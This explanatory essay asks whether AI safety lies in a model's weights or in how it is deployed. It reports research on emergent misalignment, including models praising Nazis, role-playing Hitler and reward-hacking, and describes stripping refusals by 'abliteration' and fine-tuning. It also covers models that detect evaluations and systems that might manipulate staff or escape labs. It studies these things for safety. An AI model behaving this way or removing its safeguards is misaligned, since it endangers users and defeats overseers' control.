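# Is an AI system's safety fixed in training or made in use?

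## What it means to ask where an AI system's safety lies

AI safety is the field of research on preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this broad definition, under which work on biased or intrusive software belongs to the field as much as work on catastrophes. People in the field disagree about what can be safe or unsafe. Some say it is the trained model, the mathematical core of a product such as the chatbot ChatGPT. Others say it is the whole product, or the people and organisations that put it to use.

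Suppose a marketing firm and a sixteen-year-old use the same language model. The firm has it draft advertisements for running shoes, and an editor reads every draft. The teenager, who has thought about suicide for months, asks it for advice, alone at night. Calling the model "safe" could mean that it can't do serious harm in anyone's hands, that it can but tends not to, that the product around it would catch a dangerous reply, or only that the people who use it seldom come to harm. The firm could honestly make the last claim from its own experience, but that would tell the teenager's parents almost nothing about the risk to their child.

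A lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar question about whether the fault lay in how the company built ChatGPT or in how a teenager used it. Adam Raine, a Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 at sixteen, and his parents sued. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that he began by asking the chatbot for help with homework, later confided in it, and died as a result of "deliberate design choices". OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. It also blamed "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper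 use", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*.

### Model, system and context

A *model* is a trained neural network, which is a large mathematical function. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called *weights*, of which there are often many billions. Once training ends, the weights fix how the model responds to any input, so two exact copies of the weights are the same model, even if one runs in a hospital and the other on a student's laptop.

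Almost everyone, including the marketing firm, uses a model through software that adds standing instructions, chooses among the probable continuations, stores earlier conversations, connects the model to tools such as web search, and filters what goes in and out. The model and this software together form an *AI system*. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include organisations, incentives and working habits. On the narrower usage, those belong to the *deployment context*, which is everything outside the model that affects what it does: the rest of the AI system, the users, the organisation, the task, and the physical or online setting. A filter is therefore part of both the AI system and the model's deployment context.

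Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, divides context into other software, hardware, the physical environment, the people involved, and the social and political situation, such as a health service relying on technology because it is short of staff. Habli adds that context also shapes the model itself, since training data carry the biases of the places they came from. A model is therefore easy to distinguish from its surroundings at the moment of use, but much less so over its history.

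A model's *capabilities* are what it can do when someone prompts and equips it well. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a capability, crudely by their own admission, as a performance ceiling. A model's *propensities* are what it tends to do in a given kind of situation. In the example, the firm pays for the model's capability to write persuasively, while the model's propensities determine whether it goes along with a despairing user's bleak view of himself. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe for Whom?* that most safety tests examine capabilities and propensities without reference to a particular user or product.

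A *safeguard* is a measure meant to prevent harm. Developers can train safeguards into a model by removing dangerous material from the training data or by rewarding the model for outputs that people judge acceptable. They can also add safeguards around the model, such as filters, standing instructions and monitoring. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for policymakers, describes a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and afterwards so that the failure of one does less damage. But having several layers guarantees little by itself. If the Raines' complaint is right, OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 of their son's mentions of suicide, but the conversations continued.

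### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Engineers seldom call anything absolutely safe. Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", so someone must estimate the risk and someone must judge what is acceptable, and to whom. The usual estimate combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, which is how the European Union's AI Act defines risk. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) keep this definition but consider it not detailed enough for people who have to decide what to do about a risk, so they break risk down further with an analysis from the study of natural disasters.

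A *hazard* is a source of possible harm. *Exposure* is who or what the hazard can reach, and *vulnerability* is how badly they would be hurt. With a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the people and buildings on the slopes, and the vulnerability depends on things like shelters, evacuation plans and emergency supplies. Risk requires all three, much as a product is zero if any of its factors is zero, although Zanotti and colleagues put no numbers on them. Separating the three is useful because a government that can't stop an eruption can still reduce exposure by refusing building permits near the crater.

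The main source of risk differs from one use of AI to the next. Software that detects skin cancer poses a grave hazard because a wrong diagnosis can lead to a patient's death. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see online, may do each person little harm, but nearly everyone on the large platforms is exposed to them. Social robots used in the care of older people mostly make small social mistakes around few people, but Zanotti and colleagues worry about how vulnerable those people are.

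Kempermann and colleagues ran an experiment that, in effect, varied vulnerability and held the other components fixed. They put questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients, from the fairly secure to those with several troubles at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another language model graded the answers for safety on a scale from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for each client. Answers that scored 5 ("safe") for the generic user scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability, but the same answers scored 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for the most vulnerable. The exact scores deserve little trust, since a language model assigned them and the team made no large-scale comparison with human graders. The drop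 for highly vulnerable clients is more credible because it appeared with all three models and in both subjects.

The marketing firm's case and the teenager's differ in hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A clumsy advertisement reaches thousands of people, most of whom will shrug it off, while the night-time conversation reaches one person, who may not. The model's outputs will also differ because the requests do. The two uses therefore have different *risk profiles*, meaning different kinds of harm with different likelihoods and severities. Only the hazard depends directly on the weights, and only partly. Exposure and vulnerability lie outside the model, which is some reason to doubt that safety could be a fact about the weights alone. This reason isn't decisive, because exposure and vulnerability would add very little risk if a model's outputs were harmless enough in every setting where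 it was likely to be used.

### Three things "context makes it safe" can mean

Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop defined safety differently but agreed that it depends on context. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Such agreement is easy to reach, partly because the statement that context makes a system safe or unsafe can mean three different things.

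The plainest way safety can depend on context is causal. Context can cause harm or prevent it, as ice on a road can cause a crash and a barrier can prevent one. A parent who reads their child's conversation with a model and steps in may prevent a death without changing the model. Someone who believes that safety lies wholly in the model can accept this and say that the model was dangerous and the family was lucky.

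A stronger claim is that context is part of what makes it true that a system is safe. Twenty metres is a safe distance behind another car in slow traffic but an unsafe one on a motorway, even before anyone brakes. If AI safety works like this, then "this model is safe" is an incomplete claim unless some user or task is understood. (Philosophers would then say that safety is not an intrinsic property, meaning one that a perfect duplicate must share wherever it is.) This claim differs from the causal one in cases where nothing goes wrong. For example, a chatbot with no protection for minors can be unsafe for a fifteen-year-old who never comes to harm.

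Finally, use may alter the system itself. A chatbot with memory carries earlier conversations into later ones. A company that trains a model further on its own documents changes the weights and so, strictly speaking, has a different model. Connecting a model to an email account leaves the weights alone but gives the AI system a new ability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that many products run on another company's model, which the supplier may update after the product has passed its safety assessment. The product's owner may have no say in the update. In all these cases, however we define "safe", the system in use differs from the one that was tested.

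A later lawsuit against OpenAI shows how one history can fit more than one of these claims. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy, died by suicide in April 2026 at the age of fifteen. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' allegation that for nearly three years he had asked ChatGPT only occasional questions about homework, cameras, hiking routes and classic cars. In January 2026 he began to discuss Stoic philosophy with it, and over the next three months, they say, the chatbot steered him towards nihilism and reinforced troubling ideas about death. If these allegations are true, one can say that a new subject, and the absence of any warning to the family, allowed an existing dangerous propensity to cause harm. One can also say, without contradiction, that the chatbot was safe as a homework aid and unsafe as a philosophical companion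 for a boy of his age. Showing that the system itself had changed would take further evidence, such as evidence that stored conversations had shaped its replies or that a new model was running under the same name.

### What depends on the answer

Testers need to know what they are testing. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) to show that a model was unable to scheme, or pursue hidden goals against its developers' intentions. Outside reviewers reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that they found no description that settled whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its memory, tools, guardrails and *scaffold*, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. The case covered use inside the company, but the reviewers could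 not find full details of which teams would use the model, why, and under what oversight. A result for the model alone might not hold for the same model with a long memory and access to the company's code.

*AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar division between failures in how a model interprets and pursues a goal and weaknesses in the scaffold, permissions and oversight through which it acts. A test for the first can easily miss the second. Testing has also become harder because some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, as reported in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for that report. For those models, the test is itself a context that may affect the result.

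The answer also affects who is liable when an AI system causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) observe in *AI safety is not a model property* that if safety were a property of the model, a developer would be liable only when the model's guarantees failed. If safety depends on use, the developer can blame the user, and the user's family can blame the developer's decisions about who may use the product and for what. American courts will hear many such arguments. On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced coordinated but separate suits against OpenAI. Many of their claims resemble earlier ones against the social media company Meta, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. In November, in a different set of cases over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that it should not have to meet the standard by which psychotherapists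 must warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*. Inspecting the model's weights could not resolve that dispute, because it concerns the role a chatbot plays in a person's life.

People who agree that safety depends on context can still disagree about whether developers should be allowed to publish weights for anyone to download. Whoever downloads them gets the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train it further. If much of the safety came from those protections, publication removes it. But if the defences that matter are elsewhere, such as in the scanners that catch fraudulent email, keeping the weights secret may achieve little. Whether a system counts as "open" can also depend on context. *When Openness Fails* (2025) criticises the habit of treating openness as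 a fixed property of separate components, such as the weights or the documentation, and borrows lessons from system safety for a way of assessing it in context.

### Four positions

One position is that safety lies in the model, because its weights carry dangerous capabilities and propensities into every setting where it is used. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (O'Keefe 2024) defends a limited version, on which some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others do not. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model cannot determine whether it is being used for harm, since a request for an ordinary email may contain no information about the fraud the email will serve. Kroll and colleagues, drawing on the engineering study of accidents, treat safety as an emergent property of the whole engineered system, meaning that it arises from how the parts interact and no part has it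 alone. A tradition in the sociology of technology looks beyond the engineered system to the people who use it, and holds that their everyday practice makes it safe or unsafe.

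## The argument that safety lies in the model

People who think safety lies in the model are usually thinking of severe harms, such as a chatbot helping a novice to make a biological weapon. They can accept that the marketing firm and the teenager face different risks from the same weights. But they worry that a filter or a watchful editor protects people only where someone has put one in place, while the weights can end up anywhere. Their case is strongest in O'Keefe's limited form, which leaves some safeguards outside the model.

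### Copies leave their surroundings behind

A model's weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who downloads them can retrain the model and run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good*, an explainer for policymakers on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that retraining on specialist material, such as virology protocols, could make a model far more useful to an attacker. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model could use and retrain that model just as freely.

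Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody can then withdraw all the existing copies. A company can correct a fault in its own chatbot for every user, but if the fault is in weights it has published, it can only offer a better version and hope that people switch.

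Safeguards trained into a model stay with it when it is copied, but they are easy to remove. Many chatbots decline dangerous requests because their developers trained them to refuse. This training changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. According to the Forum post, users can remove the refusals by a method called "abliteration", or download a copy that someone else has already altered this way. Researchers have tried to build tougher safeguards, but O'Brien and colleagues report that *fine-tuning*, or further training on a smaller set of examples, consistently undoes these within several hundred small adjustments of the weights. A capability from the original training therefore tends to outlast the safeguard added to contain it.

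Keeping the most capable models closed may only delay the point at which published models match them. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues estimated that published models lag closed ones by six to twelve months, and the estimate in the later Forum post is about three months.

A copied model causes harm only if someone with the intent and means to cause harm runs it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the risks of an open model depend partly on the resources and goals of outsiders. But the developer can't know those circumstances in advance or correct them afterwards. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights has to consider the worst settings the model could plausibly reach, where the only safeguards certain to be present are those that are hard to remove from the weights.

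### Keeping a hazard out of the weights

One such safeguard would be to keep the model from ever acquiring the dangerous capability. Language models pick up most of their knowledge in *pretraining*, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict text from an enormous collection. O'Brien and colleagues removed biology relevant to weapons from such a collection, then tried to teach the missing knowledge to models trained on the rest.

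They compiled a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. Their stricter filter discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. A less strict filter did the same in that phase, but in a shorter final phase it passed flagged documents to a small text classifier and kept those it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. They then trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering, on 550 billion *tokens*, the short pieces into which software divides text.

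The team tested these models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous work, such as which modified viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. It did not test whether any of the models could help to build a weapon. Always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

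An attacker with the weights can try to teach a model what its training left out. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. The models still scored well below the unfiltered one. The team estimated that they withstood more than ten times as much tampering as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

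O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much, because someone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder for an attacker to get. The question set and its accompanying documents are fairly harmless and still cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise to assemble. How much of it an attacker would need is unknown.

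Filtering may become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed it from the training data by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computation. The filtered models scored around chance on questions from medical entrance and licensing exams but kept their performance in biology and other subjects.

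*DETER* (2026), which reports experiments with training that actively works against medical text, cautions that trends in models of up to about a billion weights may not extend to larger models or to hazardous capabilities. There is also some evidence that fine-tuning can restore missing capabilities. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose training had excluded certain viral genomes. When researchers fine-tuned it on those genomes, it improved at some tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses.

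O'Brien and colleagues found a more basic limit on filtering in their own experiments. They wrote 1,000 further questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models on each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the prompt. They could still use facts they had not learned in training, so a model connected to a search engine might find what its developers had filtered out. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

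This finding supports people who place safety in the wider system, although its practical importance depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues observe that someone who can search for a dangerous passage can also read it without a model's help. They also suggest that a company could make use of the weakness by keeping knowledge of sensitive biology out of a closed model and connecting the model to a restricted database only when serving people it trusted. The same weights would then be part of a more capable AI system for some users than for others.

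Filtering has also worked better for facts than for conduct. Models trained on data with toxic text removed were sometimes easier to trick into harmful replies than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or go along with a harmful request without such knowledge. Adding training material might work better than removing it. The Forum post describes an experiment in which extra documents about well-behaved AI systems cut a measure of bad behaviour from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened this effect but did not erase it.

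### Narrow training with broad effects

The best evidence that a model carries tendencies from one setting to another is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to other kinds elsewhere. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their work in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code with security holes. The users in these examples had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. Afterwards the model gave dangerous medical advice, made false statements and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with programming.

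To measure the effect, the researchers asked open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?" and had another language model score the answers for coherence and alignment. They counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored very low for alignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives the rate of misaligned answers in the original experiment as 20%.

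Two controls helped narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code written for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class, did not become broadly misaligned on the ordinary questions either. Neither fine-tuning nor flawed code was therefore enough by itself to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that it arises when the examples are hard to explain without assuming bad intentions.

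*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on incorrect answers in any of these fields but not after training on correct ones. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones. The team also saw the effect in a reasoning model that was rewarded for wrong answers without being given any examples to copy.

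Wang and colleagues then examined GPT-4o with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components. One component, which they labelled a "toxic persona", had become more active in the misaligned versions. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions suppressed them. Because the researchers altered the component directly, this is better evidence of an internal cause than a correlation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites further work in which separately trained models converged on nearly the same internal direction. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which questions would draw worse answers afterwards.

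It is less clear how common the effect is outside such experiments. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the trained model had become slightly incoherent. The usual measure of misalignment also has problems. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports a test in which models trained on harmless aesthetic preferences gave misaligned answers 5.88% of the time, compared with 4.01% in an earlier experiment that used deliberately harmful code. Either training on harmless preferences can also make a model malicious, or the scoring measures something other than malice.

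To improve the measurement, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on more than 3,000 items. For twelve of the datasets they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers, and the controls hardly changed. The researchers scored the misaligned models from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible result. Averaged over the datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size.

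Since every model received the same training examples, the spread suggests that the propensity depends heavily on the model. The two extreme scores may partly reflect other causes, however. Ministral-3-14B also became less competent, which may account for part of its score, and the training method may have left much of Qwen3.8-27B unaffected because of its unusual design. The team trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

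### Propensities that wait for a cue

Even in the original experiment, the wording of the prompt mattered. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the questions resembled programming tasks. In their own experiments, they looked for models that seemed safe until the prompt contained such a cue.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 80% were ordinary dishes without fish and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to mention a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. These answers were not confined to poisoned food, so fish had become a cue for bad behaviour in general.

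In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. Asking the model to write its answer in a programming format raised the rate to 25%.

Attempts to repair a misaligned model worked better, but not completely. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000, and the model then passed the standard tests, but it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when given the programming instruction. This rate is low, but a developer who didn't know about the insecure code would have had little reason to test the model with that instruction.

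The cues can also be hard to guess. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to repeat it elsewhere. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset that taught GPT-4.1 to answer as Adolf Hitler when questions came in a certain format. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and most of the resulting models then rarely or never claimed to be Hitler, even in that format. But some often claimed to be Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

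These experiments are all small and artificial. Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic one at Anthropic, in which a model had learned to exploit flaws in how its programming tasks were scored and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training removed the misalignment in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model used tools to carry out tasks.

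Someone who thinks safety lies in the model can reply that these cues only reveal what the weights contain. Before its fine-tuning, GPT-4o did not give misaligned advice when prompted in a programming format, so the difference must come from the training. This is a good reply, but it makes the propensity much less general than the phrase "a misaligned model" suggests, since the same weights could produce different behaviour on a cookery site and a fishing forum.

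Prompts can also cause broad misalignment without any change to the weights. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines cases in which the harmful examples are in the prompt. It cites evidence that the effect grows when the model is instructed to prioritize the context, and finds that the effect also depends on how the prompt presents the examples. The weights still determine how the model responds to such a prompt, but the user, or whoever wrote the web pages the model reads, determines whether it receives one.

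### Danger before deployment

The arguments so far concern models already in use. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argues that waiting until then to address safety may be too late. He criticizes policies under which a developer builds a system, evaluates it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. Such policies suit cars, because a faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road. Korzekwa thinks they fail for advanced AI, for two reasons.

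Nobody can yet reliably tell from tests how a finished system will behave in use. A programmer once evolved software to classify images, and the results were so good that he became suspicious. The images came from two databases, one slower than the other, and the software was classifying them by how long they took to arrive. In another case, a researcher wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment, and the mutations he was trying to remove survived.

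Korzekwa's second reason is that an AI system could do serious harm to the public while its developers are still building or testing it. A sufficiently capable system might manipulate the staff or exploit weaknesses in the computers it runs on to gain influence outside the laboratory. In 2023 he supported this mostly with theory, along with minor examples such as a game-playing program that exploited a bug to raise its score. He allows that rules like those for products may help when combined with other rules.

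If he is right, regulators can't leave safety to whoever eventually deploys a model. But this doesn't show that safety lies in the weights alone, because a laboratory is a setting too. What a model can do to the outside world during testing depends partly on its network access, its tools' permissions and how easily it could persuade its supervisors. If the model can change these conditions, they offer less protection, and its own capabilities and propensities matter more.

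### Why developers set capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The risks of copying and of early danger help explain why developers' safety frameworks use these thresholds. Waiting for the first harmful use before requiring safeguards would be too late if the weights had already spread, and basing the requirement on the intended use would miss unintended ones. Good behaviour in tests is weak reassurance when a change of topic can alter it, but a developer can at least try to measure capability before release, without knowing who the users will be.

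O'Brien and colleagues collected three examples from 2025. Anthropic activated the third level of its safety protocols for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people "with basic STEM backgrounds" to obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI, as a precaution, treated ChatGPT Agent as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind warned that later versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might reach its critical level for helping novices cause harm. None of the three companies said it had shown that a model had crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI acted because their models might have crossed one, which makes sense if a mistake could be both severe and irreversible.

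Whether a model crosses one of these thresholds depends on more than its weights. Anthropic's threshold refers to a type of user, and how much a model helps such a person depends on what they could manage without it. If better guides to the same work became freely available, an unchanged model would add less risk. The experiment with biology abstracts suggests that a model could also fall short of a threshold when it answers from memory but pass it when it has the right papers. Anyone measuring a capability therefore has to decide which tools, documents and further training to assume. The developer of a closed model can restrict these and try to enforce the restrictions, but a developer that publishes the weights has to assume whatever an outsider could plausibly supply.

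Some questions about safety depend only on the model, mainly questions about what it cannot do. If the weights contain no virology, the model can't supply any from memory, whoever is asking and even if every filter around it fails. A model with that knowledge may be useful to a vaccine laboratory and dangerous in other hands. A model without it becomes less limited when people give it virology material to work from.

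## The argument that a model cannot judge how it is being used

A model that knows virology would be much safer if it could help vaccine laboratories and refuse attackers, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it usually cannot tell them apart. They published *AI safety is not a model property* in March 2024, when companies were investing heavily in *red teaming*, in which testers attack a model to see what harm they can get out of it. Policymakers were looking for a threshold of training computation above which a model would count as risky. Both groups assumed that studying a model could show whether it was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think it barely makes sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people will use it.

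### Ordinary requests with harmful purposes

Narayanan and Kapoor's first example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a dangerous link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. But such an email may say only that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click a link. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. The only way a model could avoid writing phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails, which would make it useless to a marketing firm.

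The second example is a terrorist who wants to make a biological weapon. Narayanan and Kapoor say that instructions for creating pathogens are already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result. A model might help with this work, but most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. To guarantee that it never helped, the model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests.

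Their last example is disinformation. They cite research which found that true but misleading stories on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could therefore ask a scrupulously truthful model for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing himself.

In each case, the harm depends on facts that are missing from the request, and the person planning the harm decides what information the model gets. The model must therefore treat harmful and harmless requests alike. When most requests are harmless, refusing them all would block too much legitimate use, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Against phishing, those defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work just as well on emails that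 people write themselves.

Developers might one day prevent *jailbreaks*, the tricks that make a model break the rules it learned in training, but this argument would still hold. A fraudster's request for a polite email about a deadline doesn't require the model to break any of those rules, so even a model that resisted every jailbreak would write it.

The argument fits phishing better than biology. Some questions in a biological weapons project would reveal their purpose, and models may now offer more help than a web search. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a study in which leading models showed more practical, unwritten knowledge of virology than 94% of expert virologists. If a model's help is that valuable, it matters less that the basic instructions are online.

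### Where the argument stops

The essay is mainly about misuse, which for Narayanan and Kapoor includes cheating on homework as well as fraud. They think their argument applies less strongly to bias, accidents and similar failures. They also set aside the harm done by models that give wrong legal or medical advice, where they accept that it makes sense to study the models.

The argument also mostly doesn't apply to the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death. By OpenAI's own account, he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts, so the conversation itself contained the fact that made it dangerous.

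Narayanan and Kapoor grant exceptions even for misuse. Sexual images of children are wrong however they are used, so a model can refuse to produce them without further context, and Narayanan and Kapoor call training it to do so important. Reproducing copyrighted text from memory is another exception. They originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. A developer can still have its model refuse to produce any nudes, which they consider a reasonable trade because people need a chatbot to produce nudes less than they need it to write emails.

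They don't call alignment or red teaming useless. Their complaint is that safety work has to look at much more than the model.

### What a refusal rule costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 identically worded requests for an email telling customers that their account needs attention by Friday and giving them a link. Marketers send 9,900 of the requests and fraudsters send 100. A rule based only on the words must refuse both groups at the same rate. If it refuses a share *r* of the requests, it wrongly refuses 9,900*r* requests from marketers and answers 100(1 − *r*) from fraudsters. Whatever the value of *r*, the rule refuses 99 requests from marketers for each one it refuses from a fraudster.

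| Rule (invented numbers) | Marketers wrongly refused | Fraudsters answered |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Refuse half at random | 4,950 | 50 |
| Refuse everyone | 9,900 | 0 |
| Refuse only flagged accounts | 198 | 20 |

The best rule depends on how bad the two mistakes are. If answering a fraudster is *L* times as bad as refusing a marketer, the total harm is 9,900*r* + 100*L*(1 − *r*). This is a straight line in *r*, so the total is always lowest at one end. The chatbot should answer everyone when *L* is below 99 and refuse everyone when it is above 99. A good email scanner lowers *L*, because a phishing email that nobody receives does little harm. For help with a biological weapon, *L* could be in the millions, and refusing everyone might then be better even if attackers were far rarer than one in a hundred.

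The last row of the table adds a fact about the account. Suppose the company flags accounts that are less than a day old and have no verified business, and that this catches 80 of the 100 fraudsters but only 2% of the marketers. Refusing the flagged accounts would wrongly turn away about two and a half marketers for each fraudster stopped, instead of 99. Most of the flagged accounts still belong to marketers (198 of 278), so the company might ask for proof of identity before it refuses. If nine in ten of those marketers supplied it and no fraudster could, only about 20 marketers would be refused.

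Fraudsters would adapt, perhaps by buying older accounts. If the flag then caught only 40 of them, the other 60 would get their email. Real requests also differ from one another more than these do, and the wording sometimes reveals a fraudster. But a fraudster who knows which words lead to a refusal can copy a marketer's wording.

A company can also catch misuse afterwards by looking at the account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than building safety into the model. An investigator can study hundreds of requests from one account and may have evidence from an attack of what the requests were for. The developer of a downloaded model can't review requests this way. In 2024 there was little reliable evidence of how well this monitoring worked, because developers disclosed little about it.

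### Marginal risk and early warning

Refusing to write a fraudster's email achieves nothing if another chatbot writes the same one. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend assessing *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Suppose that, in the invented example, 90 of the 100 fraudsters would get their email elsewhere. Refusing everyone then prevents only ten fraudulent emails, with 990 wrongful refusals for each one prevented.

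The estimate of marginal risk has to account for existing defences, and it can differ sharply between kinds of misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor had worked with a larger group on a method for estimating marginal risk for open models. The group judged the risk low for automatically finding flaws in software but substantial for intimate images made without consent.

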